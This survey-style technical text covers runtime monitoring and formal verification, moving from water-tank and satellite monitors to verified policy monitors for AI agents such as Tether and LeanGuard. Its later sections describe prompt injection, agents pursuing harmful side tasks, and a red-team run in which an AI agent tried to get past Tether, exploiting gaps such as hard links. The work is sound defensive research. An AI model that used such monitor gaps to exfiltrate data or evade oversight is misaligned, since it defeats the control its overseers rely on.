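To prevent overflow, contraction-safety lowers the tank's flow limit from (*m* − *x̂*)/ε to (*m* − *x̂* − 3Δ)/ε. The margin is 3Δ because the true level may start Δ above the reading, the next reading may be Δ above the true level, and the proof has to cover levels another Δ above that.

The result also depends on the gauge staying within its stated error. If the gauge sticks, the theorem no longer applies. Mitsch and Platzer leave detecting such faults to sensor fusion, which compares several sensors.

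### One history for the whole record

If every step passes with exact readings, the whole run is safe, because the model's run for each step ends in the recorded state where the next one begins. With uncertain readings, the steps may not connect, because the check can pass them by assuming one state at the end of a step and a different state at the start of the next.

Suppose the valve is shut, Δ is 0.05, and the gauge reads 8.00, 8.10, 8.20 and 8.30. Each step passes, since a constant level of 8.05 explains the first pair of readings, 8.15 the second and 8.25 the third. But no constant level explains all four readings, so water must be getting in.

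According to Mitsch and Platzer, after *n* passing steps the true level may differ from the model's prediction by as much as 2Δ(*n* + 1). This bound is 0.4 for the three steps above and 10.1 after a hundred steps, which is more than the tank holds. A contraction-safe controller would still keep the water below the limit, but the record would no longer be evidence that the tank behaves like the model.

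Their remedy is a *rolling state estimator*, which keeps track of the range of levels consistent with all readings so far. In the example, the range after the first reading is 7.95 to 8.05. The second reading is consistent with 8.05 to 8.15, so only 8.05 remains. The third is consistent with 8.15 to 8.25, which excludes 8.05, so the monitor raises the alarm. When the valve is open, the estimator first shifts the range by the predicted change. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this monitor also preserves the invariant, provided the range never widens and the controller is contraction-safe for it. A narrower range also lets the controller use a smaller margin.

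They illustrate the difference with two aircraft, one of which measures the other's constant speed of 0.5 with an error of up to 0.1. When the speed began to drift, the pairwise monitor accepted the readings at times 6 and 7 and rejected one only at time 8, after a large jump. The bounds built from the whole history revealed the drift earlier. Someone checking a finished record has all the readings, so there is no reason to check them only in pairs.

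Mitsch and Platzer also simulated several systems, typically for 100 runs of 50 cycles, and injected random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94% of the tank steps that raised no alarm were free of deviations, and the monitor accepted 93% of the steps it should have accepted. For a train controller, the figures were 100% and 98%. The theorem guarantees that the tank's level stays safe, but not that the monitor detects every disturbance, so the missed deviations don't contradict it.

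Allowing for sensor error also makes the formulas longer. The tank's monitor has 30 operators when it allows for a disturbed valve and 100 when it allows for a faulty gauge. For a robot that avoids collisions, the numbers are 275 and 10,980. The attempt to simplify the larger formula hit a two-minute time limit.

### Quantities that nobody measured

A valve may deliver a different flow from the one the controller ordered, and the log may contain only the order. If the real flow stays within a known distance of the order, the monitor can test whether some flow in that range explains the recorded levels. For an order of 0.5 and a disturbance of up to 0.05, two seconds of filling from level 8 may end anywhere between 8.9 and 9.1. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a step that passes this test preserves the invariant, as long as the invariant does not mention the unmeasured flow. In this case, each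 step starts at exactly the level where the previous one ended, because the log contains the exact level at both ends of each step.

The safety proof must allow for the same disturbance. In their 2016 paper, Mitsch and Platzer gave the tank a gauge error Δ, a flow up to *d* times the ordered one, and a clock that may run slow by a fraction *c*. The flow limit in that model is

```
(m − x̂ − Δ) · (1 − c) / (d·ε)
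```

With Δ = 0.05, *d* = 1.1 and *c* = 0.01, the limit at a reading of 8 falls from 1 to about 0.88. The limit subtracts Δ only once because that proof concerns only the true level. The 2016 theorem about monitors still assumed that the log contained the true level, and the 2018 work removed that assumption.

Records of discrete events have a similar problem, since a missing entry may mean "no" or "unknown". Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat every absent fact as false. Their example is a rover that inspects a nuclear site and must not abandon its mission unless it meets gamma radiation. Suppose the rover meets gamma radiation and rightly turns back, but its sensor cannot tell the type of radiation, so the trace does not mention gamma. A standard monitor then wrongly reports a violation.

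Ferrando and Malvone replace each fact with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false", and record neither when the sensor reading is inconclusive. The monitor can then also return verdicts such as "undefined". They prove that any "satisfied" or "violated" verdict is the same one a monitor with complete information would return. This method is stricter than that of the TLA+ tools, which fill gaps in a log with any values that fit. It suits logs of software agents, where fields are often missing.

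### Replacing a decision and predicting a deviation

An alarm during the run is useful only if something can still be done. Mitsch and Platzer define a *fallback control* as a program whose every possible decision passes the controller monitor, and prove two theorems about what it can repair.

One theorem covers bad decisions by the controller. Suppose the invariant holds and the monitor rejects a forbidden action before it reaches the valve. If the fallback's decision replaces the controller's and the physics follows the model, the invariant still holds at the end of the cycle.

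Physical deviations are harder to handle, because a monitor can detect them only from the next reading. By the other theorem, the invariant would still hold if the fallback acted from the state at the *start* of the deviating step, but that moment has passed by the time the reading arrives. The theorem also assumes that the physical system follows the model once the fallback takes over, which is doubtful if a pipe is still leaking into the tank.

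The *prediction monitor* from the 2016 paper addresses this by leaving room for a deviation in advance. Mitsch and Platzer take the physical part of the model, let its rates of change differ from the modeled ones by up to a bound δ, and limit its duration to ε. With α_δ for this disturbed physics, the condition is

```
⟨α_ctrl⟩ (Υ⁺ ∧ H ∧ [α_δ] J)
```

The diamond requires the model to permit the recorded decision, and the box requires *J* to hold after every disturbed run that could follow it. For the tank, the box lowers the limit on the flow from (*m* − *x*)/ε to (*m* − *x*)/ε − δ. At level 9, with *m* = 10 and ε = 2, the controller monitor accepts a flow of 0.5. If an unmodeled inflow adds 0.05 per second, the level reaches 10.1 before the controller runs again. A prediction monitor with δ = 0.05 would accept a flow of at most 0.45, and the level would reach at most 10.

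The accompanying theorem covers every moment up to the next sample, which the model monitor cannot do for a tank that deviates from its model. Some bound like δ is unavoidable because water could have surged and receded between two readings, however many the log contains, and only a limit on how fast the level can change rules that out. An engineer has to justify this limit from the pipes and pumps, since the logic cannot supply it. A higher value than necessary makes the controller more cautious.

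### Sparse logs and a bounding model

*F* needs a log entry for every control cycle. *Offline and Online Energy-Efficient Monitoring of Scattered Uncertain Logs* (Ghosh and André, 2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) handles logs in which most time steps have no entry. It uses a *bounding model*, a description that includes everything the system can do and more. In this model, the next state is the current state multiplied by any matrix from a given set. Each log entry gives a region of possible states and either a time or a range of possible times.

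For each pair of neighbouring entries, the algorithm does the following:

1. It starts from the earlier entry and computes, one time step after another, a region that contains every state the system could have reached.
2. If no such region overlaps the unsafe states, the gap is safe.
3. If one does, the algorithm takes the overlapping part and computes where the system could go from there by the time of the later entry.
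4. If the result overlaps the later entry, the algorithm answers "unsafe". Otherwise the dangerous path does not fit the log, and the algorithm discards it.

Suppose the tank is unsafe above level 10, its level changes by at most 0.5 per time step, and the log shows level 9 at step 0 and 8.5 at step 5. The level could have reached 10.5 by step 3, but from above 10 at step 3 it could not have fallen below 9 by step 5. An overflow at step 4 would leave even less time to fall, so the log rules out an overflow. If the second entry were 9.2, an overflow would be possible, and the algorithm would return "unsafe" even if the real level had never risen above 10.

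Ghosh and André prove that a "safe" answer is correct for every time step, including those without an entry, though not for the moments between steps. An "unsafe" answer means only that a violation is possible. When times are uncertain, the algorithm repeats the calculation for every combination of possible times.

The proof assumes that the bounding model covers the real system, but the algorithm does not test this assumption. If a log showed the tank dropping from 9 to 3 in a single step, the algorithm would not flag it, because both levels are safe. A ModelPlex model monitor would reject the step. In the terms used earlier, the algorithm performs runtime verification of a property with help from a model, not a conformance check.

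Ghosh and André tested the method on a model of automated anesthesia, in which the drug's concentration in the patient's plasma must stay between 1 and 6. All four logs below came from safe runs.

| Uncertainty of each entry | 20% chance of an entry per step | 40% chance of an entry per step |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | safe, 51.40 s | safe, 32.92 s |
| Larger | false alarm, 1.73 s | safe, 35.93 s |

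Uncertain times have a similar effect. For an aircraft circling an object, with a 7% chance of an entry at each step, the algorithm confirmed safety when the times could be off by 2 or 6 units, but raised a false alarm when they could be off by 8.

The timing of the entries also matters. In an online version, the monitor requests a sample only when the next state could be unsafe under the bounding model. Over 2,000 time steps of the anesthesia model, 84 such samples were enough to establish safety. A random log of the same run had 115 entries, and the offline algorithm raised a false alarm at the 35th. Ghosh and André generated all these logs from the bounding model itself, so the experiments measure precision and speed but not how well such a model would fit a real patient.

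### Checking a neural certificate only near the run

All the methods so far start from a finished proof or a trusted model. For a system controlled by a neural network, a proof over the whole state space may be infeasible. Engineers often train a second network, *B*, as a *barrier certificate*, which assigns a number to each state and serves as the inductive invariant. *B* must be at least zero in every initial state and negative in every unsafe one. Wherever *B* is at least zero, the rate at which it falls must also stay within a limit that shrinks to zero as *B* does. If *B* meets these conditions, the system can never enter the unsafe region, but training does not guarantee that *B* meets them.

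Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the conditions only where the system is about to go. They count test points on a grid to compare this with checking the whole space. With 100 points along each axis, a six-dimensional space needs 100⁶, or a trillion, while a single path through it needs about 100.

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor samples the system every ε seconds. A *safety horizon* *h* is the warning time a fail-safe needs, such as the time it takes to stop a vehicle. At each sample, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach in the next 2ε + *h* seconds, and a verifier tests the certificate throughout that region. The 2ε allows up to ε for the calculation and another ε until the next result is ready, leaving *h* for the fail-safe. They prove that if every calculation finishes within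 ε, a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the run for at least the next *h* seconds. After one negative verdict, all later verdicts are also negative.

They implemented this for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each, so the verifier only has to solve linear inequalities. The monitor needs the limits on the controller's commands, but not access to the controller itself. If the predicted region touches an unsafe state, the monitor finds a piece on the boundary where *B* = 0, checks it, and moves on to neighbouring pieces within the region.

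The experiments simulate one satellite approaching another, with a state of six numbers and a new command every 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues compared the monitor with SEEV, a tool that verifies the whole certificate in advance, and ran the monitor from 323 random starting states.

| Certificate network | SEEV | Runs with an alarm, looking 4 s ahead | Runs with an alarm, looking 20 s ahead |
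|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The eight-layer network provides the strongest evidence for the method, because the monitor found faults in a certificate whose validity SEEV could not determine. An alarm means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, which does not imply that the satellite was in danger. Even with the invalid certificate, the monitor found no fault on most runs when it predicted only four seconds ahead, because those runs stayed away from the places where the certificate fails.

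The average calculation took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds between commands. But the theorem requires every calculation to finish in time, which an average does not establish. Henzinger and colleagues expect delays near the boundary of the certified region, where the verifier has many pieces to check and a fail-safe has the least time to act. Someone checking a finished record has no such deadline and could run the same local checks on the regions between recorded states. They would still have to trust the equations of motion and the command limits that the monitor uses for its predictions.

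## Checking an AI agent's actions against a proved policy

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or running commands on a computer. Its next action may depend on anything it has read, including instructions that an attacker has planted in a document (*prompt injection*). Nobody can write equations for a language model's behavior as engineers can for a satellite's motion. Proofs about agents therefore cover only a *policy*, the rules that a separate program applies to every action the agent proposes, and a state machine that tracks what earlier actions did.

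The water tank's proof already treated the controller this way. Its formal model allowed any choice of flow (`f := ∗`) and then tested the choice. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) do the same for an agent. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declare the language model as a procedure that returns an action but has no body. Dafny then has to prove the safety property for every action the procedure could return. The proof holds however capable or deceptive the language model is, because it covers any action the language model might return.

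The value of such a proof depends on which actions the agent can take. Moon and Varshney verified the central loop of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with only four kinds of action. They proved, for instance, that the agent can read files only inside one folder and can call only listed tools. Coding agents, however, work mainly through shell commands. If the actions included "run any shell command", the proof would guarantee little, because a shell command can start any program and its text often does not reveal what that program will do.

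*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, evaluates commands by their effects instead. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system, translates the effects into *abstract actions* and checks those against a policy written in Lean. The effects reach the real system only if the policy allows them. The team assumes that an attacker may control every command and know the whole policy, but cannot alter the monitor.

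### Labels for files and for the agent's context

Tether attaches a *label* to data. In the team's policy, a label has two parts, a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order) and an integrity level (Trusted or Untrusted). ⊑ means "no stricter than", and ⊔ joins two labels by taking the stricter value of each part. For example, (Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) is (Sensitive, Untrusted).

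The security state *S* has three components:

- The *context taint*, *T*, is the label of everything that has entered the language model's context, the text it works from. It starts at the lowest label, (Public, Trusted).
- The *privilege* is User or Admin.
- The *label map*, σ, gives a label to each file and network address. It has separate entries for attributes such as content and location, but σ(*r*) here means the label of the content of *r*. The user supplies the initial labels as patterns, such as "Secret" for any path that contains a certain folder name.

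Tether has eleven abstract actions, and all but the two that send data out over the network can change this state. Seven of the eleven show how the labels work:

| Abstract action | Meaning | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|
| read(*r*) | the agent sees the content of *r* | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) |
| write(*r*) | the agent writes to *r* from its context | σ(*r*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ *T* |
| copy(*a*, *b*) | the content of *a* replaces that of *b* | σ(*b*) becomes σ(*a*) |
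| concatenate(*a*₁, *a*₂, *b*) | *b* receives the content of both files | σ(*b*) becomes σ(*a*₁) ⊔ σ(*a*₂) |
| delete(*r*) | *r* disappears | σ(*r*) becomes the lowest label |
| uploadNet(*r*, *h*) | the host *h* receives the file *r* | none |
| escalatePrivilege(*p*) | the agent gains the rights *p* | the privilege becomes *p* |

The full rules for copying and concatenating also join in a label for the destination's folder, which is Public in the examples below. Copying does not change *T*, because the language model does not see the content. Reading can raise *T*, and no action lowers it. Many information-flow systems have an action that lowers a label, but Sistla and colleagues did not need one for their policy. Uploading changes no label, so the formal model does not track what a host holds after an upload.

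A policy Π takes the current state and a proposed action and returns *allow* or *deny*. Each rule names a kind of action and a condition on the state. One applicable rule that denies the action is enough to block it, and a default decides when no rule applies. If δ is the function that changes the state as in the table, the *monitored transition function* is

```
δ̂(S, a) = δ(S, a)    if Π(S, a) = allow
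δ̂(S, a) = S          if Π(S, a) = deny
```

The second line means that an agent cannot change a label or gain a privilege by attempting something forbidden. The team also proved in Lean that nobody can cancel a denial by adding a more permissive rule, and that the order of the rules does not matter. The prototype runs the policy in Lean, so it makes decisions using the same definitions as the proofs.

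### The same upload before and after a copy

Suppose an agent works with a company's server inventory, `data/servers.csv`, labeled Sensitive, and a status report, `scratch/report.txt`, labeled Public. The agent may read the inventory locally and upload reports to an outside site. A simplified rule allows an upload only if the file is labeled Public.

| Step | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
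|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| 2 | copy the inventory into the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | upload the report | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The agent types the same command in steps 1 and 3, so a monitor that looks at each command in isolation must allow both or block both. Tether distinguishes them because σ records what happened in between, just as *approved* recorded an earlier event in the file program. If the agent copies the inventory to the report through a temporary file, the report still gets the label and the upload fails. The agent can still upload a second report copied from a public template.

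A monitor could instead search a log of past events. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an Amazon system that does this, and find that Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copying actions. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* steps, the number of patterns is *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ, which is 120 for three kinds and four steps. A longer chain would not match any of them. Recursive policies avoid this problem. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets a rule follow the origins of an event through any number of steps, even from one agent to another.

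Under the simplified rule, an agent that has displayed the inventory could retype it into an upload. The full rule therefore tests *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) instead of σ(*r*) alone. Because *T* never falls, an agent that has seen Sensitive data cannot upload even a harmless report to an outside site for the rest of the run.

### A theorem about traces of every length

With two dozen rules and long lists of exceptions, a policy can contain a loophole that nobody notices. Tether lets its author describe a bad state and ask whether any sequence of actions can reach it. If exec(*S*₀, *ā*) is the state after the trace *ā*, the claim to prove is

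```
for every finite trace ā:   exec(S₀, ā) is not a bad state
```

One requirement is that Secret data never enter the agent's context. A state is bad if the confidentiality of *T* is Secret, and the proof assumes that *T* starts at most Sensitive. Only two actions change *T*: reading a file and receiving a reply from the network. The policy allows them only if the source's label is at most Sensitive, and joining two such labels cannot produce Secret. All other actions, and all denied actions, leave *T* unchanged. "*T* is at most Sensitive" is therefore an inductive invariant, so the requirement holds by induction on the length of the trace.

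If the policy had no rule for network replies, the proof would fail for that case. A trace consisting only of a reply from a source labelled Secret would then be a counterexample.

Sistla and colleagues have a language model write either the proof or a candidate counterexample, and Lean checks the result. The model's mistakes may waste time, but Lean rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust it to be right. The search has a limit and can also end without an answer.

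A badly chosen theorem is still a danger. Moon and Varshney found this when they had language models write specifications as well as proofs. In one experiment, the property concerned a variable that should have recorded the program's effects, but the generated model never wrote to it, so the property was true only because the variable was always empty. The proof passed Dafny's verifier and three extra checks that the team had designed to catch weak specifications.

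The theorem for Tether's benchmark policy covers every initial state and every finite trace of actions that the policy allows. It states that all seven of these invariants hold:

| Invariant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If *T* starts at Sensitive or below, it stays there, and data labelled Secret at the start never enters the agent's context. |
| No tainted escalation | Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the policy denies every increase in privilege. |
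| System integrity | The policy denies every change to a protected system path, apart from listed exceptions. |
| No tainted protected edits | Once the agent has seen such data, only cache files remain as exceptions. |
| No exfiltration | Secret data reaches only local hosts. Sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services. |
| Host blocklist | The policy denies every transmission to a blocked host. |
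| Host allowlist | If the task has an allowlist, the policy denies network actions that involve any host outside it, except local hosts and the application's services. |

The guarantees about secret access and exfiltration are stronger because they define data flow in terms of the actions themselves, without using the labels. If the rule for copying failed to pass on a label, *T* could stay low while Secret data entered the context. A theorem about *T* alone would still be true, but the theorem about data flow would be false, and Lean would reject any proof of it.

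### From shell commands to abstract actions

The theorem concerns sequences of abstract actions, whereas an agent produces shell commands. Tether's *abstraction function*, a component called Isolate, connects the two by observing *system calls*, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. It handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and records the system calls. A local proxy holds back every outgoing network request.
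2. For each process, it keeps a set of the files the process has read. When one process passes data to another, the second inherits the first one's set.
3. It translates the calls into abstract actions. If a process writes to a file, the action is a write when its set is empty, a copy when the set has one member, and a concatenation when it has more. If the process prints to the screen, Isolate adds a read for every file in the set, because the agent will see the output. If it sends data over the network, each file in the set counts as uploaded.
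4. The monitor evaluates these actions. Isolate then commits the changes to the real file system or throws them away.

The proxy has to allow or block each network request before the command ends, because nobody can take back data that has left the machine. Isolate therefore checks each request against everything the command has done so far.

Details of the translation can determine whether a file keeps its label. When a program appends text to a file, the old content remains, so Isolate counts the file itself as a source. If it treated the append as a plain copy, the new text's label would replace the file's label, and a Sensitive file could be relabeled Public.

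In general, no procedure can determine from system calls alone which of the bytes a program read influenced the bytes it wrote, so Isolate treats every byte read as an influence on what was written. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes the date into `b.txt`, Isolate reports a copy from `a.txt` to `b.txt`. The TLA+ tools, by contrast, resolve gaps in a log in the run's favour.

If Isolate reports a flow that did not happen, a label may become too strict, and the monitor may block something harmless. If Isolate misses a flow that did happen, the label is too lax, and the monitor may allow an upload that the policy should stop. The theorem is still true in that case, but it no longer describes the machine. All of Tether's guarantees depend on this mapping, which Sistla and colleagues call a *semantic contract* and have not proved correct. It is part of the trusted base, along with the operating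 system's kernel, the tracing tool, the file-system layer, the proxy and Lean.

This kind of tracing misses some channels. Programs can exchange data through shared memory without ordinary read and write calls, so Tether blocks access to such mechanisms. The prototype can decrypt secure web traffic only for the simulated sites in the experiments.

### Testing the abstraction function

Since the mapping has no proof, the team tested it by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Each test begins with a generated plan, such as "combine two files, copy the result, then upload it". The fuzzer uses the plan in two ways:

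- It turns the plan directly into abstract actions, which gives the correct answer by construction.
- It turns the same plan into a shell script and picks a random mechanism for each step, since Linux offers many ways to copy a file. Isolate runs the script and infers the abstract actions from the system calls.

The Lean monitor then evaluates both sequences under the same policy. If the decisions or the final labels differ, the mapping probably contains an error.

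The team also told an AI agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past the monitor. It had to send out a protected file in five tasks and alter a protected path in five others, with up to 15 rounds per task. Over three versions of Tether, the attacks' success rate fell from 40% to 0%. Sistla and colleagues report the bugs from fuzzing and from these attacks together. One gap they name is that Isolate had not accounted for hard links, which give a single file a second name.

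These tests show that the mapping had gaps and that the team could repair them, but they cannot show that none remain. The fuzzer draws on mechanisms that its developers thought of, so it would miss any mechanism that neither they nor Isolate's programmers considered. In the attack experiment, a language model screened out every action beyond Tether's scope, so the 0% applies only to effects that Tether models.

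### Results on recorded agent runs

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software tasks in ten simulated production environments. An agent carries out an ordinary task in every run, and in the adversarial runs it also pursues a harmful side task. The team replayed the recorded commands step by step inside Tether, using the same 24 rules throughout. Only the initial labels and lists, such as permitted hosts, varied with the environment and the main task.

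For comparison, the same runs were given to Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge commands. Auto Mode was tested both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: benign runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: benign runs blocked |
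|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 (86.9%) | 77 (35.3%) | 142 (97.9%) | 78 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 164 (82.4%) | 32 (14.7%) | 143 (98.6%) | 23 (1.7%) |

The table covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action and had a rule for each action's effects. The team also excluded attacks that break no rule about data flow or data access. Within this set, Tether could miss an attack only through a fault in the mapping, the policy or the initial labels. Blocking all 344 attacks is good evidence that these three parts worked together, but weak evidence of what share of all attacks Tether would stop.

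The excluded runs are mainly of two kinds. In the first, the attack consists entirely of permitted operations, such as a harmful change to code that the agent is supposed to edit, and only someone who understands the code can recognise it. Sistla and colleagues put the share of runs that require such judgment at 28.2% for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% for LinuxArena. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, whose inner workings Tether does not model. A stricter policy can detect and block these operations, but it cannot tell harmful uses from harmless ones. The paper does not make clear whether these percentages refer to all replayable runs or only to those outside the table.

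Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected paths that the task had not requested, and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts. The other 17 came from reading protected files, often by accident. For example, a text search through the whole disk opens every file, so Isolate treats the secret ones as seen by the agent, and the monitor blocks the agent's later actions.

Tether's false-alarm rate of 4.7% across both benchmarks may still be too high in practice. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would raise about 47 false alarms for each attack. The rate may also be higher on new tasks, because the team refined its policy by trying candidate versions on benchmark runs. On LinuxArena, the language model with the policy raised fewer false alarms than Tether and missed only two attacks. But the model's verdicts can change from one attempt to the next, and no theorem limits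 what it might let through.

### Proofs about other parts of the system

Several other teams prove different things about a policy before they enforce it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied agents that call structured tools, such as one for changing an order. Their policies can refer to earlier events. For example, a policy might require that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. They wrote a separate mathematical definition of what a policy means and proved in Lean that the monitor's decisions always agree with it. On a customer-service benchmark, agents without the monitor carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with it carried out none. The success rate was 70.9% when refusals came with an explanation and 72.7% without a monitor, a difference that was not statistically significant.

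On a second benchmark, the same monitor cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy there did not let the agent change anything.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also verifies the agent's plan. The agent first writes its plan as a small program with branches, and Dafny checks that every path obeys the policy. Dafny would reject a plan that cancels a flight reservation without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor checks each call during the run. On 207 tasks with four language models, the system committed no violations and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives.

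Policies also change, and a revision can have unexpected effects. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example with permissions that an agent uses up. The first permission allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. Someone then extends the first permission to cover either file. An agent that deletes A now uses up the first permission, so it can no longer delete B, which was a legitimate task, but it can delete A again, which was forbidden. Their checks, with proofs in Lean, certified all 21 revisions in a test set that kept every legitimate task possible, and none of the 30 that did not. Certification does not establish that a revision is safe, since raising a limit on sending emails keeps every old task possible but also permits an unwanted second email.

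Policies about single requests are simpler to analyse. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial service that checks a whole set of rules for conflicts before applying them to an agent. In one example, a rule denies bulk discounts on limited-edition products. After an editor adds the condition "and more than 200 units", the analysis shows that an order of 73 units now gets the discount, even though the edit looks stricter. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a similar tool for policies that AI agents write. The tool either proves that a rule holds for all inputs or returns an input that breaks it.

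Labels have a known weakness that none of these proofs about rules removes. A program can reveal a secret by *not* doing something. Suppose a flag starts as true, and a program sets it to false unless an account balance is high. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so a monitor that follows only executed steps never labels the flag, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found this leak in an earlier defence called CaMeL. They designed a language for writing agents and proved in Lean that secret inputs cannot affect the public results of any program in it, except through whether the program finishes. On a banking benchmark, an agent written in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

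Their theorem compares runs that differ only in their secrets. A single trace cannot violate such a requirement, so the requirement is not a safety property, and Sistla and colleagues list it among the things Tether cannot guarantee.

All these systems depend on facts and rules that come from outside the proof. In *VeriGuard* (2025), verified code decides whether an action is permitted, but a language model extracts the values that the code uses. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses Lean to check a formal model of approvals that expire, but not whether the approval service keeps its records correctly. *PerMIT* (2026) has machine-checked theorems about an agent's stored memory, but relies on a written argument that the Lean model matches the paper's definitions. The rules often begin as ordinary prose. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing systems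 usually let a language model translate them without validating the result. For LeanGuard and Soteria, language models also wrote a first draft of the rules, but people then reviewed them by hand.

### Replaying a stored sequence of actions

Tether makes its decisions during the run, but its definitions also allow a check afterwards. This is an inference from the definitions, not a result that Sistla and colleagues report. The functions Π and δ involve no randomness and depend only on the state and the action. The condition for a permitted step from *S* to *S*⁺ is therefore

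```
Π(S, a) = allow   ∧   S⁺ = δ(S, a)
```

This corresponds to the tank's monitor condition *F*. A verifier who has the policy, the initial state and the stored actions can compute every later state and decision without running the language model again. If the policy allows every executed action, the theorem covers the sequence, so all seven invariants hold for it.

LeanGuard provides practical evidence that this kind of replay works. After the experiments, Sankar and colleagues ran its stored logs through Lean and reproduced all 7,720 decisions from the live runs.

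The verifier needs the exact policy from the run, including that task's labels and host lists, because a different list could turn a denial into a permission. Replaying abstract actions also assumes that Isolate's translation is correct. To check the translation, the verifier needs the underlying system calls and proxy records, and has to rerun the abstraction function on them.

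## What an agent's log must record

Sankar and colleagues could reproduce LeanGuard's decisions because its logs contained everything the decisions depended on. Most AI agent logs are kept for other purposes, such as debugging or scoring a benchmark, and may lack facts that a safety check needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by using an existing monitor, MonPoly, to check runs already recorded in public benchmarks.

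These are property checks, done without a formal model or prior proof. A conformance check has to read the same kind of log, so a missing approval or a misread tool call would make its result unreliable too.

### One rule and a four-event log

MonPoly compares logs with formulas of *metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL). In this logic, the rule "every destructive action was approved earlier" is

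```
□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a) )
```

The sign □ means "at every point in the log", ♦ means "now or at some earlier point", and ∀*a* means "for every *a*", where *a* is the thing the agent destroys, such as a file. The logic is "first-order" because its formulas can refer to data in this way, and "metric" because they can also limit the time between events, for example by accepting only approvals from the last 24 hours.

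Suppose an agent's log contains four events:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved(draft.txt) | nothing to check |
| 2 | destructive(draft.txt) | holds, because of the approval at time 1 |
| 3 | destructive(notes.txt) | violated |
| 4 | approved(notes.txt) | nothing to check |

The log breaks the rule at time 3. The approval at time 1 is for a different file, and the one at time 4 comes too late.

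MonPoly users give the tool the negation of their rule, so every match is a violation (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017, *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*). For this rule, the negation is `destructive(a) AND NOT ONCE approved(a)`. MonPoly would report the time of the violation, 3, and the file involved, notes.txt.

How the log groups events can change the verdict. MonPoly treats events in the same entry as simultaneous, and ♦ includes the present. If a logger wrote a deletion and its approval into one entry, the rule would hold even if the deletion had come first.

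MonPoly cannot evaluate a rule about the future that has no time limit. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) has such a rule, which forbids any event from mentioning a person after that person's data has been erased. The solution is to check each mention for an earlier erasure, with the formula `mentions(s) AND ONCE erasure(s)`. MonPoly can evaluate rules with a deadline, such as one that requires a manager to approve every report within six days of publication. However, if the log ends on the third day without an approval, MonPoly by default treats the log as complete and reports a violation.

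### Five rules on three benchmarks

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of the same form as the one above. Each requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating and configuring a device. They applied the rules to three collections of recorded runs:

- AgentDojo contains tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The attacked runs contain prompt injections.
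- STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one and lead up to a harmful final call.
- R-Judge contains records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

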